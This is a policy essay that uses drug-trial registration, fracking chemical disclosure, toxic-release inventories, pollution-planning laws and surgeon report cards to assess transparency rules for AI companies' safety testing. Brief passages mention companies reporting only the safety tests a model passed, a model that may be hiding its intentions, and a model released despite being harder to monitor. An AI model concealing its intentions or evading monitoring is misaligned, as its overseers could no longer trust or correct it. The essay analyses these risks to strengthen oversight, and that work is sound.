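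This explanation still needs a direct test. Wang studied the 2017 rule and Hsu and colleagues studied the 2007 law, so the fall in new projects and the rise in trials of existing drugs come from different periods. A direct test would count trials of novel and existing drugs before and after the same rule, in the same data. If trials of novel drugs held steady after 2017, disclosure would have added research on old drugs without displacing much other research, and the main drawback would be the delay.

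### A register for AI safety tests

An outsider can list the drug trials that began and see which never produced results. A post on PLOS, a scientific publisher's site, reports that the researcher Isabelle Boutron calls this "collective accountability". Nobody can make such a list for the tests behind an AI company's system card. A company that commits to its safety tests in advance could enter each one in a public register, so that readers would know how many results to expect.

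A trial plan works as a check because it has a date, names a specific measurement and can be compared with the published result. Most AI safety documents lack at least one of these features. A safety framework has a date but covers models that don't exist yet, usually in general terms. A system card can be very specific, but it normally names the tests only when it reports the scores. The threshold OpenAI set in advance for a biochemistry test and xAI's former limit on dishonesty are exceptions.

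A useful entry would have to specify in advance the choices that can change a model's score, such as the number of attempts and how refusals are handled, and the result that would change the company's plans. An entry that promised only to "evaluate biological risks" would be as vague as a trial plan that promised only to measure patients' health. The eight trials from 2024 with missing or vague outcomes show that researchers leave such gaps even when asked for a precise answer on a form.

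Advance registration is also easier to evade in AI. A drug trial takes years, needs hundreds of patients and requires approval from an ethics board, so a company can't easily run one in secret before registering it. An AI company can run many tests in an afternoon and then register only the ones its model passed. Preventing this would require the company to register its tests before the model was close to its final form, or to let an outsider choose and run some of them.

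The strongest sanction in medicine was the journals' refusal to publish unregistered trials, which meant researchers had to register before they could get the publication they wanted. AI companies publish on their own websites and don't need a journal's approval. A regulator or a large customer could set a similar condition by refusing a model whose tests the company had not registered.

A register shouldn't discourage unplanned investigation, which may be how a company discovers a danger that nobody thought to test for. Drug trials leave room for such investigation by separating the primary outcome from all other results. An AI company could likewise publish unexpected findings and mark them as unplanned.

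Delays like those in drug research are a risk mainly when companies must disclose failed training methods, rather than safety test scores. One model's score on a safety test is a poor guide to how a rival's model would score, so ρ is low and a company gains little by waiting for a rival's result. A finding that an expensive new training method fails is more likely to hold at other companies. If companies had to publish such failures promptly, each would have more reason to let another try the method first.

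## Fracking: compulsory disclosure of chemical recipes

In 2010, American states began to make oil and gas companies publish the chemicals they used in hydraulic fracturing, or fracking. The companies were still improving their mixtures by experiment and had kept them secret instead of patenting them. They therefore had no patents to stop rivals copying the mixtures, as a drug company still does after it publishes its trial results. AI companies also rely on secrecy to protect methods that change quickly, so a rule that made them publish how they train or test their models would resemble fracking disclosure more than the publication of drug trials.

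A fracking company drills into shale and pumps in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure to crack the rock and release gas or oil. Chemicals typically make up only 2% or 3% of the fluid, but they help carry the sand into the cracks, protect the metal casing and limit bacteria. The choice of chemicals can greatly change how much a well produces. Some of them are toxic. Congress had exempted fracking from part of the federal drinking water law, so companies had no national duty to name what they injected. By 2015, eighteen states had adopted their own disclosure laws.

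The forms are much more specific than an AI company's safety framework. For each new well, a company gives its name, the exact location, the dates of the work, and the name and concentration of each chemical, except those it claims as trade secrets.

### How Pennsylvania's recipes became public

Researchers who study disclosure usually can't see what companies did before they had to publish it. Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by Viewing?*, avoided this problem by studying Pennsylvania, which introduced its rule in two steps. From February 2011, companies had to report their chemicals to the state. The public could read these reports only through a subscription database that was sometimes 18 months out of date, or by booking an appointment weeks ahead and looking through about 25 paper documents a day. In April 2012, Pennsylvania began requiring companies to post the recipes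 on FracFocus, a public online register.

Fetter and colleagues obtained older reports through right-to-know requests and other means, and their assistants spent about 1,800 hours typing in the data. Together with the FracFocus forms, these reports gave them the recipes of 4,862 wells up to May 2015. Companies already had to report how much gas each well produced, so once a recipe was online, competitors could see both the method and the results.

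The researchers also knew when each recipe appeared online. After the April 2012 rule, half of the recipes took more than 49 days to appear, so at any time competitors could see some recent recipes but not others. If companies copied from the register, the recipes for their new wells should resemble those already online more than those not yet published, whereas a general drift toward the same chemicals would make them resemble both.

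To measure how alike two wells are, let *A* be the share of the first well's mixture, by concentration, that consists of chemicals also in the second. Let *B* be the same share for the second well. Their similarity is

*s* = *AB* / (*A* + *B* − *AB*).

If *A* is 80% and *B* is 50%, for example, the similarity is 0.44. It is 0 if the wells have no chemicals in common and 1 if they use the same chemicals, even in different proportions.

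### Little convergence, but larger gains

Recipes from wells drilled by different companies scored about 0.2 lower on similarity than recipes from wells drilled by the same company. When the later company could have seen the earlier recipe, the score was about 0.01 higher. Disclosure therefore closed roughly 5 to 7% of the gap between companies. With 11.8 million pairs of wells, even a tiny difference looks statistically significant, and the reported margins of error don't account for each well appearing in thousands of pairs.

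The convergence also disappears among the roughly 73% of wells whose fracking contractor Fetter and colleagues could identify. In pairs of these wells from different companies, visible recipes were slightly less similar than hidden ones, but recipes were about 0.1 more similar when the two companies used the same contractor. Contractors seem to have spread recipes much more effectively than the register did.

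The evidence that copying raised output is stronger. The researchers measured how closely each well's recipe resembled the recent recipes of productive companies. Wells that more closely resembled the visible recipes produced more gas, while resemblance to hidden recipes made no clear difference. For an otherwise average well drilled by the company Hunt in north-eastern Pennsylvania, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of resemblance to visible recipes raises predicted output in the first six months by 29%, from 403,000 to 520,000 cubic feet per foot of well. Moving between the same percentiles in the amount of fluid pumped raises it by 16%. The estimated effect of resemblance shrank by about two-fifths when the researchers controlled more precisely for how much gas the rock held.

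This result is puzzling, because a chemical should work equally well whether or not its user knew that a rival had tried it. Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2021), in an unfinished later draft of *Learning by Viewing?*, suggest that location explains it. Shale is harder in the north-east of the state than in the south-west, and a company that reads a form learns which kind the recipe was for, so it can adapt other parts of its method. In the draft, resembling a productive company's recipe was associated with higher output only when the recipe was visible and came from the same region.

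The draft doesn't claim that copying caused the higher output. Companies that read their rivals' forms carefully may also drill carefully, which could itself raise output. If the explanation is right, though, a published method is much more useful to a reader who knows the conditions in which it worked. An AI company may gain little from adopting a rival's safety test if it doesn't know what kind of model the rival tested and how.

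### Fewer experiments

Fetter and colleagues tested whether disclosure discouraged new recipes by comparing each well with the 1,000 most recent ones. A computer program grouped wells with similar chemicals, and the researchers counted a well as an experiment if it belonged to no group. The fixed number matters because a new recipe is more likely to resemble an old one when there are more old ones to compare it with.

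Companies experimented in 6.6% of wells before April 2012 and 3.8% afterwards. The researchers divided companies into four groups by how productive their wells were, after allowing for location, gas prices and other inputs.

| Companies | Experiments before, as a share of wells | Experiments after, as a share of wells | Other companies' wells that followed an experiment, before | Other companies' wells that followed an experiment, after |
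|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most productive quarter | 10.3% | 3.5% | 0.06% | 0.64% |
| Second quarter | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.18% | 0.56% |
| Third quarter | 4.9% | 1.5% | 0.03% | 0.21% |
| Least productive quarter | 7.4% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

Fetter and colleagues conclude that the best companies experimented less because rivals could now copy them. The top row fits this explanation well, although the earlier figure comes from only 11 experiments in seven months. NBER's *Fracking Disclosures by Firms Spur Productivity, Slow Innovation* (2019) summarises an older version of the analysis, in which the fall was from 15% to 5.7%. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size.

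The other rows fit less well. Companies in the second quarter by productivity experimented slightly more, even though rivals copied them almost as often as they copied the leaders. The least productive companies cut their experiments sharply, but nobody copied them before or after disclosure. They may instead have cut back because they could now read better recipes for free. *Industry Dynamics with Social Learning* (Steck, 2018) describes this kind of free-riding in a model of fracking in North Dakota. In the model, companies that expect to learn from others have less reason to experiment when uncertainty is high. Drug companies seem to have responded to disclosure similarly, by waiting for their rivals' results.

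Some experiments may also have gone undetected. When two wells use the same chemicals, the similarity measure doesn't reflect differences in proportions, so a company that began testing different doses of familiar chemicals would seem to have stopped experimenting. The paper's counts of chemicals also include only those that companies named, so a company that tried a new ingredient and withheld its name as a trade secret could appear to be using a conventional recipe. Finally, Pennsylvania's industry was maturing, and the study has no comparison state to show how much experimentation would have fallen without the rule.

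Evidence from other industries makes it plausible that companies lose a real competitive advantage when they have to disclose trade secrets. Fetter and colleagues cite a survey of 3,240 American industrial laboratories, in which managers in the petroleum industry considered secrecy effective for protecting 57% of their new processes, and patents for 37%. Fetter and colleagues also compare forced disclosure of a trade secret to shortening a patent. Some well-known studies found that patent length made no difference to research, which would suggest that the loss is small, but other economists think this result reflects peculiarities of the cases studied.

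The timing in Pennsylvania also helps separate the effect of publishing recipes from the effect of reporting them to the state. In the seven months before the recipes became public, companies already had to give them to the state, and the most productive companies still experimented often. Experiments fell after competitors could read the recipes too. This supports the proposal by Charnock and colleagues that AI companies give sensitive details to regulators and publish only summaries.

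### Cleaner water

Lawmakers wanted disclosure to make fracking safer, and the best evidence that it did comes from rivers and streams. Water that returns to the surface from deep shale is very salty. An earlier paper, *Large-Sample Evidence on the Impact of Unconventional Oil and Gas Development* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2021), linked new wells to higher concentrations of certain salts in nearby surface water, though at levels well below toxic limits. Researchers could therefore use salt levels to look for pollution without relying on company reports.

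*Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) used these salts to study disclosure laws that took effect in 16 states at different times between August 2010 and March 2015. Its difference-in-differences design compared areas with fracking to nearby areas without it, before and after each law took effect. The data contain 325,351 water measurements from 2006 to 2019.

After disclosure, salt concentrations in the fracking areas fell by 14% relative to other areas in the same state, and by 9% relative to closer areas in the same river sub-basin. Some of the comparison areas lay downstream and may have received the same pollution, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. Using only comparison areas on higher ground gave an estimated fall of about 17%. The decline was clear for three of the four salts, but not for bromide.

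Several checks link the decline to fracking and the disclosure laws. Salt levels did not fall significantly in areas with only conventional drilling, which the laws didn't cover. Other measures of water quality, such as phosphorus, showed no consistent change. Salt from a new fracking well usually peaks three to six months after drilling begins, when large amounts of wastewater reach the surface. This peak was 22% smaller after disclosure. In four states with suitable records, spills and other incidents also became 5 to 6% less common. Changes in other fracking rules explained little of the improvement.

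Companies drilled slightly fewer wells, but more than 90% of the decline in pollution came from polluting less per well. Safer drilling was affordable. The International Energy Agency had estimated that building a stronger well would add $800,000 to its cost and treating the wastewater properly another $1.6 million, when a well cost between $4 million and $12 million in total.

Companies' handling of wastewater improved, even though the forms list only what a company pumps into a well, not what comes back up or where it goes. The forms seem to have drawn attention to the whole operation. Companies may have worried more about a spill at a well that the neighbours now knew about than about any particular line on the form. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would have led us to expect companies to clean up their published recipes and neglect everything else.

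Bonetti and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring public pressure. After the laws took effect, local newspapers published more articles on fracking's environmental effects, local anti-fracking groups reported more volunteers, and protests became more common. None of these had been rising beforehand. Water quality also improved more where there was already a local newspaper or environmental group, where press coverage or volunteering grew most, and where publicly traded companies owned more of the wells. It improved further when FracFocus made its forms easier to find and use.

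Places with newspapers and active environmental groups may differ in other ways, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall fall in salt. Still, their results are consistent with each other, and the researchers found little support for the main alternative explanation, that companies learned cleaner methods from one another's forms. Water quality improved about as much where the toxicity of recipes changed a lot as where it changed little.

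Bonetti and colleagues found that companies reported a smaller share of hazardous chemicals once disclosure was compulsory. They note that Fetter had reached the same conclusion in *Fracking, Toxics, and Disclosure*. A company can lower the reported share by replacing a toxic chemical or by withholding its name, so this evidence is less convincing than the salt measurements, which companies couldn't edit. The reported change in recipes also seems to have contributed little to the cleaner water, though less toxic recipes could still protect people after a spill of unused fluid.

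Public pressure would probably work less well on AI companies than on fracking companies. People living near a fracking well can see the trucks and test the stream, and they suffer if something goes wrong. There is no comparable group for an AI company's internal use of its models, and outsiders can't measure that use independently, as they can measure the salt in a river.

### What companies withheld

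Every state let companies withhold the name of a chemical that qualified as a trade secret but still required them to disclose the amount. *Firms commonly withholding chemical reports on fracking* (Mineo, 2015) describes a Harvard study by Kate Konschnik and Archana Dayalu of more than 96,000 FracFocus forms containing nearly two million ingredient entries. Companies withheld 16.5% of the chemicals between 2012 and April 2015. An earlier federal study had found 11% for 2010 to 2012, when more of the reporting was voluntary. Konschnik had expected legal requirements to make the forms more complete, and thought companies would take more care if regulators showed that they took the forms seriously.

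The rise could have happened without any company becoming more secretive. Suppose half of all companies report voluntarily and withhold 11% of their chemicals. A law then makes the other half report, and they withhold 22%. The average share withheld rises to 16.5%, as in the two studies, yet the share of all chemicals that the public can identify rises from 44.5% to 83.5%. Researchers would have to follow the same companies over time to tell this effect from growing secrecy.

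Suppliers held some of the missing information. According to Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Gaps in Fracking Chemical Disclosure Rules May Pose Threat to Human Health* (2022), the leading oil and gas states generally didn't require chemical manufacturers to disclose what was in fracking products. Colorado became the first to require this explicitly, starting in 2023. A well operator can't publish an ingredient that its supplier keeps secret, and an AI company that buys training data or safety tests from a contractor may have the same problem.

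Withholding chemical names may have weakened public pressure less than one would expect. Water quality improved somewhat more in states that made trade-secret claims harder, but the difference could be due to chance. Chicago Booth, a business school, reports a study by Jiang and Xin of bottled-water purchases after fracking disclosures. Purchases rose by about the same amount whether or not companies in a county had withheld chemical names as trade secrets. Grossman's sceptical buyers would have assumed the worst about the missing names and bought more bottled water in the counties where names were withheld. People seem to have responded mainly to learning that fracking was happening nearby.

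If so, states might have achieved much of the improvement in water quality by publishing each well's operator, location and dates, and sharing the full recipes only with regulators and doctors. But Bonetti and colleagues couldn't test the parts of the form separately, and lists of toxic chemicals probably helped campaigners attract attention.

The most useful feature of the fracking forms for AI may be that outsiders can count the missing names. Each form has an entry for every ingredient, named or not, so researchers can calculate that 16.5% are unnamed and compare companies or states. California lets AI companies redact their safety documents if they describe the kind of material they removed, but without a standard list of entries, nobody can work out what share is missing. A standard form for safety tests could require an entry for each test a company ran, even if it withheld the details.

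### When copying helps

Copying can help when companies can tell which methods work. Fracking companies could choose whom to copy because the state published each well's gas output. They had no similar figures for each well's pollution, which may be why copying raised output without making the water cleaner.

AI companies often have the same information problem with safety. A company that copies a rival's training method can soon find out whether its model scores higher, but if it copies a test for a rare danger, it may not learn for years whether the test works. This makes the kind of imitation DiMaggio and Powell described riskier for safety tests than for fracking recipes.

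Suppose five companies each use their own test for a dangerous ability that all their models have. Each test misses the ability 20% of the time, independently of the others, so on average one company misses it. Now suppose they all switch to a published test that misses the ability 10% of the time, but always for all five companies at once. The average number of companies that miss it falls from 1 to 0.5, but the chance that all five miss it rises from about 1 in 3,000 (0.2⁵) to 1 in 10.

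The shared test is better if each company has to find the danger for itself, but separate tests are much better if one company's discovery would warn the others. Companies could get both benefits by running the shared test alongside their own, but someone would have to keep paying to develop tests that seem to duplicate an established one.

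## Toxic chemicals: public inventories and compulsory reduction plans

Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to publish how much of each toxic chemical they release, which is a result rather than a method like the one fracking companies had to publish. In the 1990s, some states also made factories study how they could use or release less, and write a plan. Together, the two policies offer some evidence on whether companies change their methods more when outsiders can see their results or when they have to examine their own methods.

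### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a gas that killed an estimated 2,000 people. Soon afterwards, a leak in West Virginia put 150 people in hospital. Congress passed a law on chemical emergencies in 1986. According to *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001), a little-noticed, last-minute addition to the law also required manufacturers to report their routine releases, which are generally legal. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures every year in the Toxics Release Inventory.

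A factory has to report a chemical on the EPA's list only if it has at least ten full-time employees and, in that year, manufactured or processed more than 25,000 pounds of the chemical or otherwise used more than 10,000. It fills in a separate form for each chemical, giving the number of pounds it released to air, water and land or sent elsewhere. The federal form doesn't show how much of the chemical the factory used, even though the reporting threshold is based on that amount.

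Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999. Fung and O'Rourke, in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, attribute the drop to public pressure that the inventory made possible. A paper by Kraft, Abel and Stephan in the EPA workshop volume *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004) gives this some support. The ratio of factories cutting releases to factories increasing them was higher in states with more members of conservation groups. Releases were 21% lower in 2022 than in 2013, according to the EPA (2024).

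Much of the early decline had other causes. A 1990 law required new controls on toxic air pollution. Three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40% of the fall in releases to rivers and lakes. Graham and Miller found that one had closed, one had cut production because demand was weak, and one had installed equipment under a legal settlement with the EPA. There are no comparable national figures from before the inventory, so researchers can't check whether releases were already falling.

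Studies that try to isolate the inventory's effect disagree. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, list two that found strong effects and two that found little or none. The economist Lori Bennear compared chemicals that factories had only recently been required to report with chemicals they already reported. In slides from a talk, Bennear (2008) described only limited evidence that trends differed between the two groups.

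The best evidence on production methods comes from chlorine factories, which can use mercury cells, diaphragm cells or membrane cells. Membrane cells are the cleanest. Stavins and Miller's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* describes a study of these factories from 1976 to 2001. Factories that had to report to the inventory were no more likely than others to adopt membrane cells, nor were those with older technology more likely to close. The industry became cleaner mostly because new factories used membrane cells and old ones shut down. Other environmental rules helped close the old ones by reducing demand for chlorine.

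### What a falling number can mean

Factories calculate their own figures, and the EPA (2015) warns that they use "readily-available data". A factory can estimate how much solvent evaporates, without measuring it, by multiplying the amount it uses by the share it assumes is lost. Changing that assumption changes the reported release even if nothing at the factory has changed.

Suppose a factory uses 12,000 pounds of a listed solvent a year, and a third of it evaporates. The table shows four things the factory might do the following year.

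| What the factory does | Release it reports (pounds) | Solvent that evaporates (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that a quarter evaporates instead of a third | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Switches to a solvent that isn't on the list | None | 4,000 |
| Cuts its use to 9,900 pounds | None | 3,300 |
| Installs a filter that catches half the vapour | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The filter makes the largest real cut, but two of the other choices produce larger reported cuts. Switching solvents may help or harm the neighbours, depending on how toxic the new solvent is. Even if both solvents were on the list, the inventory wouldn't show which had happened, because it records pounds without weighting them by toxicity.

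Most of the early reductions seem to have been real. *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998) surveyed factories by telephone about what had caused large changes in their releases. According to Currie and Schmieder (2008), in *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*, changes in operations and production levels explained over 90% of the reductions. But a factory can also release less by making fewer goods, without improving its methods, and the survey relied on companies' own accounts.

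Changes in reporting can still outweigh real changes in a single year's total. The EPA announced a small national decline in toxic releases for 2004. OMB Watch's *EPA Releases 2004 Toxic Release Inventory, Draws Questionable Conclusions* points out that new reporting standards had lowered the mining industry's figure by 14%, and that the national total would have risen slightly without them.

Errors can also make a company look worse than it is. Reporters at ProPublica found figures in the inventory that seemed to show flagrant misconduct, then learned that none of it was true. Anyone could have seen the figures on the EPA's website, yet there had been no outcry. Disclosure can't put much pressure on a company if nobody objects to alarming figures.

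### Checking reports against the air

The EPA also runs air monitors, which let outsiders check companies' reports against data the companies don't control. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that factories reported with the concentrations at these monitors. When factories reported large drops, the monitors did not always show similar ones. A monitor may also pick up pollution from traffic or other factories, so a mismatch in one place doesn't prove that a particular factory misreported.

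De Marchi and Hamilton's second test used Benford's law, a regularity in the first digits of many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large. The share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*),

which is 30.1% for 1 and only 4.6% for 9. Guessed or rounded figures often break this pattern. When the monitored concentrations of a chemical followed a similar declining pattern, de Marchi and Hamilton expected the reported emissions to do so too. For lead and nitric acid, which were both heavily regulated, they did not. De Marchi and Hamilton took this as a sign that factories were not estimating these emissions accurately.

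Later results are more favourable. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) applied Benford's Law to lead again and reported *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) found that total releases from 7,684 sites fitted the law closely, and concluded that errors and manipulation were not widespread.

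That conclusion is too strong. Totals for all chemicals can hide a problem with one of them. Benford's law also holds when every number in a set is multiplied by the same amount, so if every factory reported 40% less than it released, the figures would still pass. The test can expose some careless or invented numbers, but only measurements like those from the monitors can detect an estimation method that is consistently too low.

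### Factories that stopped reporting

In the federal data, a factory that eliminates a chemical looks the same as one that has dipped below the reporting threshold. A 1989 Massachusetts law makes it possible to tell them apart. Factories there also report how much of each chemical they use, and when they stop reporting one, the state asks them why on the form.

Bennear, then called Lori Snyder, used these data in a paper in the EPA volume. She counted 3,758 cases between 1990 and 1999 in which a factory reported a chemical one year but not the next. Factories gave a reason in only a third of these cases, because the question was optional. Factories said in 844 of the 1,271 answers (66%) that they still used the chemical but in an amount below the threshold. They said in another 87 that they had switched to a different chemical, and in 60 that they had eliminated the chemical without a substitute.

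Bennear then estimated which of the factories that had stopped reporting had also dropped below the threshold, based mainly on how close they had been to it. Nobody knows how much these factories went on releasing, so she calculated the state's total under different assumptions. Total releases fell by 54% between 1991 and 1999 if these factories released nothing more, as users of the data normally assume, but by 31% if they kept releasing the last amount they had reported. Missing reports could therefore account for up to 43% of the apparent reduction.

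Some evidence supports the second assumption, though it sounds extreme. In the 287 cases where a factory dropped below the threshold and later came back above it, releases were slightly higher on average after the return than before the drop. The result depends more on how Bennear treated the factories that gave no reason. When she counted only the factories that said they had dropped below the threshold, the maximum share fell from 43% to 15%.

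Missing releases affected comparisons between factories more than they affected the trend. When Bennear added the largest plausible missing releases, two-thirds of the factories in the cleanest quarter moved to a dirtier one. Campaign groups and regulators use such rankings to decide which factories to pursue, so they may overlook factories that are dirtier than they appear. Bennear (2008) published a later version of the study as *What do we really know?*

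Stavins and Miller describe dropping below the threshold as a strategic response to disclosure. Some factories probably did it to avoid reporting, but a factory that uses 11,000 pounds is more likely to fall below 10,000 than one that uses 50,000, even if it isn't trying to avoid reporting. Using less of a toxic chemical is also what the state wanted. The study gives good evidence that the reported decline is too large, but much weaker evidence that companies were deliberately avoiding the rule.

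AI companies could also be asked why a safety test has disappeared from their system cards. The Massachusetts form shows that asking for a reason takes little effort, but that most companies won't give one unless they have to.

### Plans that stay in the factory

The Massachusetts law also requires factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less and to revise it every two years (Commonwealth of Massachusetts, 2017). The factory must first work out how it uses each chemical, how much it uses, and how much becomes waste. It then lists ways to reduce these amounts, evaluates the ones that look feasible, and gives a schedule for any it decides to adopt. It must consider certain options, such as substituting another chemical or modifying the production process, according to *Developing TUR Plans*, a guide from the state's Toxics Use Reduction Institute (TURI).

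Few people see the full plan, because the company only has to send a summary to the state's environmental agency, MassDEP. The public can read that summary. According to MassDEP, a planner certified by the agency must approve the plan. A senior manager also signs a statement that it is accurate. The Massachusetts Legislature requires the company to notify all employees six months ahead and ask for their suggestions before it finishes the plan.

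In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) calls rules "management-based regulation" if they don't explicitly require a particular method or result. A factory can comply by analysing its options carefully and adopting none of them. If such rules still reduce pollution, planning probably changes what companies want to do, or what they know they can do.

Fourteen states adopted planning requirements in the 1990s. Bennear followed about 31,000 factories across the country and compared those that had to write plans with those that did not. Stavins and Miller, who led the research project, report that factories required to write plans reduced their toxic releases by 30% more than the others. Those factories were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a process, which suggests that the requirement affected their methods as well as the amount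 they released.

Stavins and Miller give a single figure for the effect and do not say how long it lasted. The effect may shrink over time because companies are likely to make the cheapest improvements under their first plan, leaving fewer for later plans. National releases followed this pattern, falling by 37% in the inventory's first five years and by only 10% in the next five.

### Whether the plans caused the decline

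States chose whether to require factories to write plans, and those that did may also have voters who care more about the environment, stricter inspectors or companies that were already improving. Bennear's analysis controlled for residents' environmental preferences, other regulations, and differences between factories and companies. It couldn't control for unmeasured factors, such as a local campaign that led to both the planning law and cleaner factories.

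Bennear's outcome measure came from the inventory, so it shared the inventory's faults. If planning led factories to use less of a chemical, more of them would have dropped below the reporting threshold, and their remaining releases would have disappeared from the data. The 30% could therefore be too high. Bennear checked whether factories with plans reported fewer chemicals, as they should have if this had happened often. The project's summary doesn't list such a drop among the effects she found.

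Bui and Kapon studied a wider range of state pollution-prevention programmes, including technical advice, grants, awards and filing fees. They followed nearly 6,500 factories from 1988 to 2003 and estimated the programmes' effects using differences in when states started them. The programmes lowered the average factory's annual releases by 11 to 15%. This reduction is smaller than the one Bennear found, but the two results don't conflict, because few of the measures Bui and Kapon studied required a plan. Their result still makes a large effect from planning less certain.

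They also found that knowledge spread to factories in states without programmes, mostly within the same industry and much less between neighbours. Fracking companies similarly gained from recipes that suited their own kind of rock. Some of the factories that Bennear used for comparison may have learned from the plans this way, which would make the effect of planning look smaller than it was.

### Why an unread plan might work

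The Commonwealth of Massachusetts says that planning changes practice because reviewing production and identifying options can reveal efficiencies and savings. A factory pays for its solvent, for example, so a manager who learns that a third of it evaporates has found a waste of money.

A company may not look for savings unless a law requires it to, because looking is expensive and often turns up nothing. Suppose a review costs $20,000 and has a one in five chance of finding a change that would save $60,000. The expected saving is $12,000, which is less than the cost of the review, so the company doesn't do it. If the law requires every factory to do the review, one in five will find the change and adopt it without further pressure. The others will write a plan and carry on as before. Companies lose an average of $8,000 each, so the requirement is worthwhile for society only if the reduction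 in pollution is worth more than that.

This fits what Stavins and Miller expect from planning laws. Factories that can reduce pollution cheaply will do so once they have looked for ways to do it, and factories that would find it expensive won't, however good their plans are. A planning law can address ignorance and inattention, but it does little when profit and safety conflict.

Anthropic's accidental exposure of its models' reasoning to graders seems to have resulted mostly from inattention. If Anthropic had been required to list every training environment and record what its grader could read, staff might well have found the error, even if the company had never shared the list with outsiders. But more self-inspection would probably not have changed OpenAI's decision to release Astra, because the company already knew that the model was harder to monitor and had commercial reasons to go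 ahead.

The evidence from factories doesn't fully separate the effects of self-inspection from those of outside pressure. The fourteen states also made companies file public progress reports, and Stavins and Miller suggest that these helped because they let people compare factories in the same industry. A better test would compare states that required both plans and public reports with states that required only plans. Still, the planning laws have a clearer effect on methods than the inventory does, even though the public could see much less of the plans.

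### What factories had to know first

California requires AI companies to describe how they approach a list of risks, which a company can do largely by stating its intentions. A Massachusetts factory had to trace each chemical through its production before it could write a reduction plan. Under a similar rule, an AI company would first document how it currently works, including which internal models can change training code, who reads their logs, how many tests it ran on its last model and how many it reported. It would then list possible improvements and explain which it had rejected and why.

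A company could be much franker in such a plan than in a published framework. If it must publish its list of rejected safeguards, it has a reason to keep the list short, and rivals could learn from the details. Massachusetts avoids much of both problems by letting the full plan stay at the factory. But the quality of the analysis then depends heavily on the certified planner, and if the planner approves anything, the state gets a reassuring summary and no improvement. Illinois will require AI companies to hire auditors, but auditors have little experience of judging whether a safety plan is good.

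Stavins and Miller conclude that planning rules are most useful when the danger is hard to measure, companies differ widely, and the regulator would need too much information to write detailed rules. AI fits this description well. But they add that better planning must actually reduce the risk. A chemical engineer who finds a leak usually knows how to stop it, but a company that finds that its model may be hiding its intentions might have no reliable remedy to put in its plan.

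Regulators would also find it harder to tell whether an AI planning law had worked. The summary of a Massachusetts plan gives past and projected changes in chemical use, adjusted for production, so the state can later compare a factory's forecast with what happened. Bennear could estimate the effect of planning because factories with and without plans all reported their releases to the same inventory. Despite its thresholds and rough estimates, the inventory was good enough to evaluate a policy that worked better than publication alone seems to have done. AI companies do not yet report any comparable set of safety measurements, so nobody could make the same comparison if one state required plans and another didn't.

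## Hospitals and nursing homes: public quality scores

American regulators have comparable measurements for hospitals and nursing homes, and they publish many of them as scores. The scores cover only part of the care, so researchers could check whether providers shifted effort from unscored care to scored care, and they found that some did. They also found that a hospital or nursing home can raise its score by treating healthier patients or by leaving bad events out of its records.

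### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990, New York's health department began publishing how many of each hospital's patients died after coronary bypass surgery. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published figures for both hospitals and surgeons that November. Early studies of New York found that deaths among bypass patients fell sharply, and credited publication with improving care.

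Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, asked whether the patients had changed instead. They used 1987 to 1994 records from Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, to compare changes in the two states with changes elsewhere, following bypass patients and heart attack patients separately. Surgeons usually have time to decide whether to do a bypass, so they can choose their patients. Heart attack patients need emergency care and generally go to the nearest available hospital, whatever its score. Report cards could therefore change which patients had a bypass, but could have little effect on who had a heart attack.

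The researchers measured how sick patients had been before treatment by the patients' hospital costs in the previous year. Between 1990 and 1994, this figure fell from $4,850 to $4,511 for bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania, while it stayed at about $3,660 in the other states. After allowing for differences between hospitals, the researchers estimated that report cards led to bypass surgery being done on patients who were about 4 to 5% less sick. Heart attack patients did not become less sick.

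Surgeons seem to have changed their mix of patients partly by operating on more of the healthier ones. Among heart attack patients, the share who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and all the increase was among those who had not been in hospital the year before. It is less clear whether surgeons also turned sicker patients away. In the main comparison, sicker patients had about as many bypasses as before, but they had about one percentage point fewer when the researchers compared the two states only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards, but other surveys found little effect.

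An AI company does much the same as these surgeons when it chooses an easier safety test.

### Why risk adjustment left an incentive

Both states adjusted their death rates for how sick the patients were. A simple way to do this is to predict each patient's chance of dying from the medical records, add up the predictions, and calculate

adjusted death rate = (actual deaths / predicted deaths) × average death rate.

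Suppose the records describe 200 patients as 70-year-olds with diabetes, and the formula gives each a 4% risk of death. The surgeon can see that half of them have mild diabetes and a true risk of 2%, while the other half have severe diabetes and a true risk of 6%. If the surgeon operates on everyone, eight patients die on average, as predicted. If the surgeon operates only on the mild cases, two die on average, where the formula predicts four. If the overall average death rate is 4%, the surgeon's adjusted rate falls from 4% to 2%, even though the surgery is no better.

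Dranove and colleagues give two further reasons for surgeons to avoid sick patients, even if the surgeons know no more about them than the records show. First, a poor surgeon may get nearly the same results as a good one on healthy patients, so treating mostly them hides the difference. Second, scores depend partly on luck. If a surgeon operates on 100 patients who each have a 3% risk of dying, there is about an 8% chance that six (twice the expected number) or more will die. Sick patients' results are harder to predict, so a surgeon who fears a ruined reputation more than they value a good score will avoid them even if the risk adjustment is right on average.

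### A better score and sicker patients

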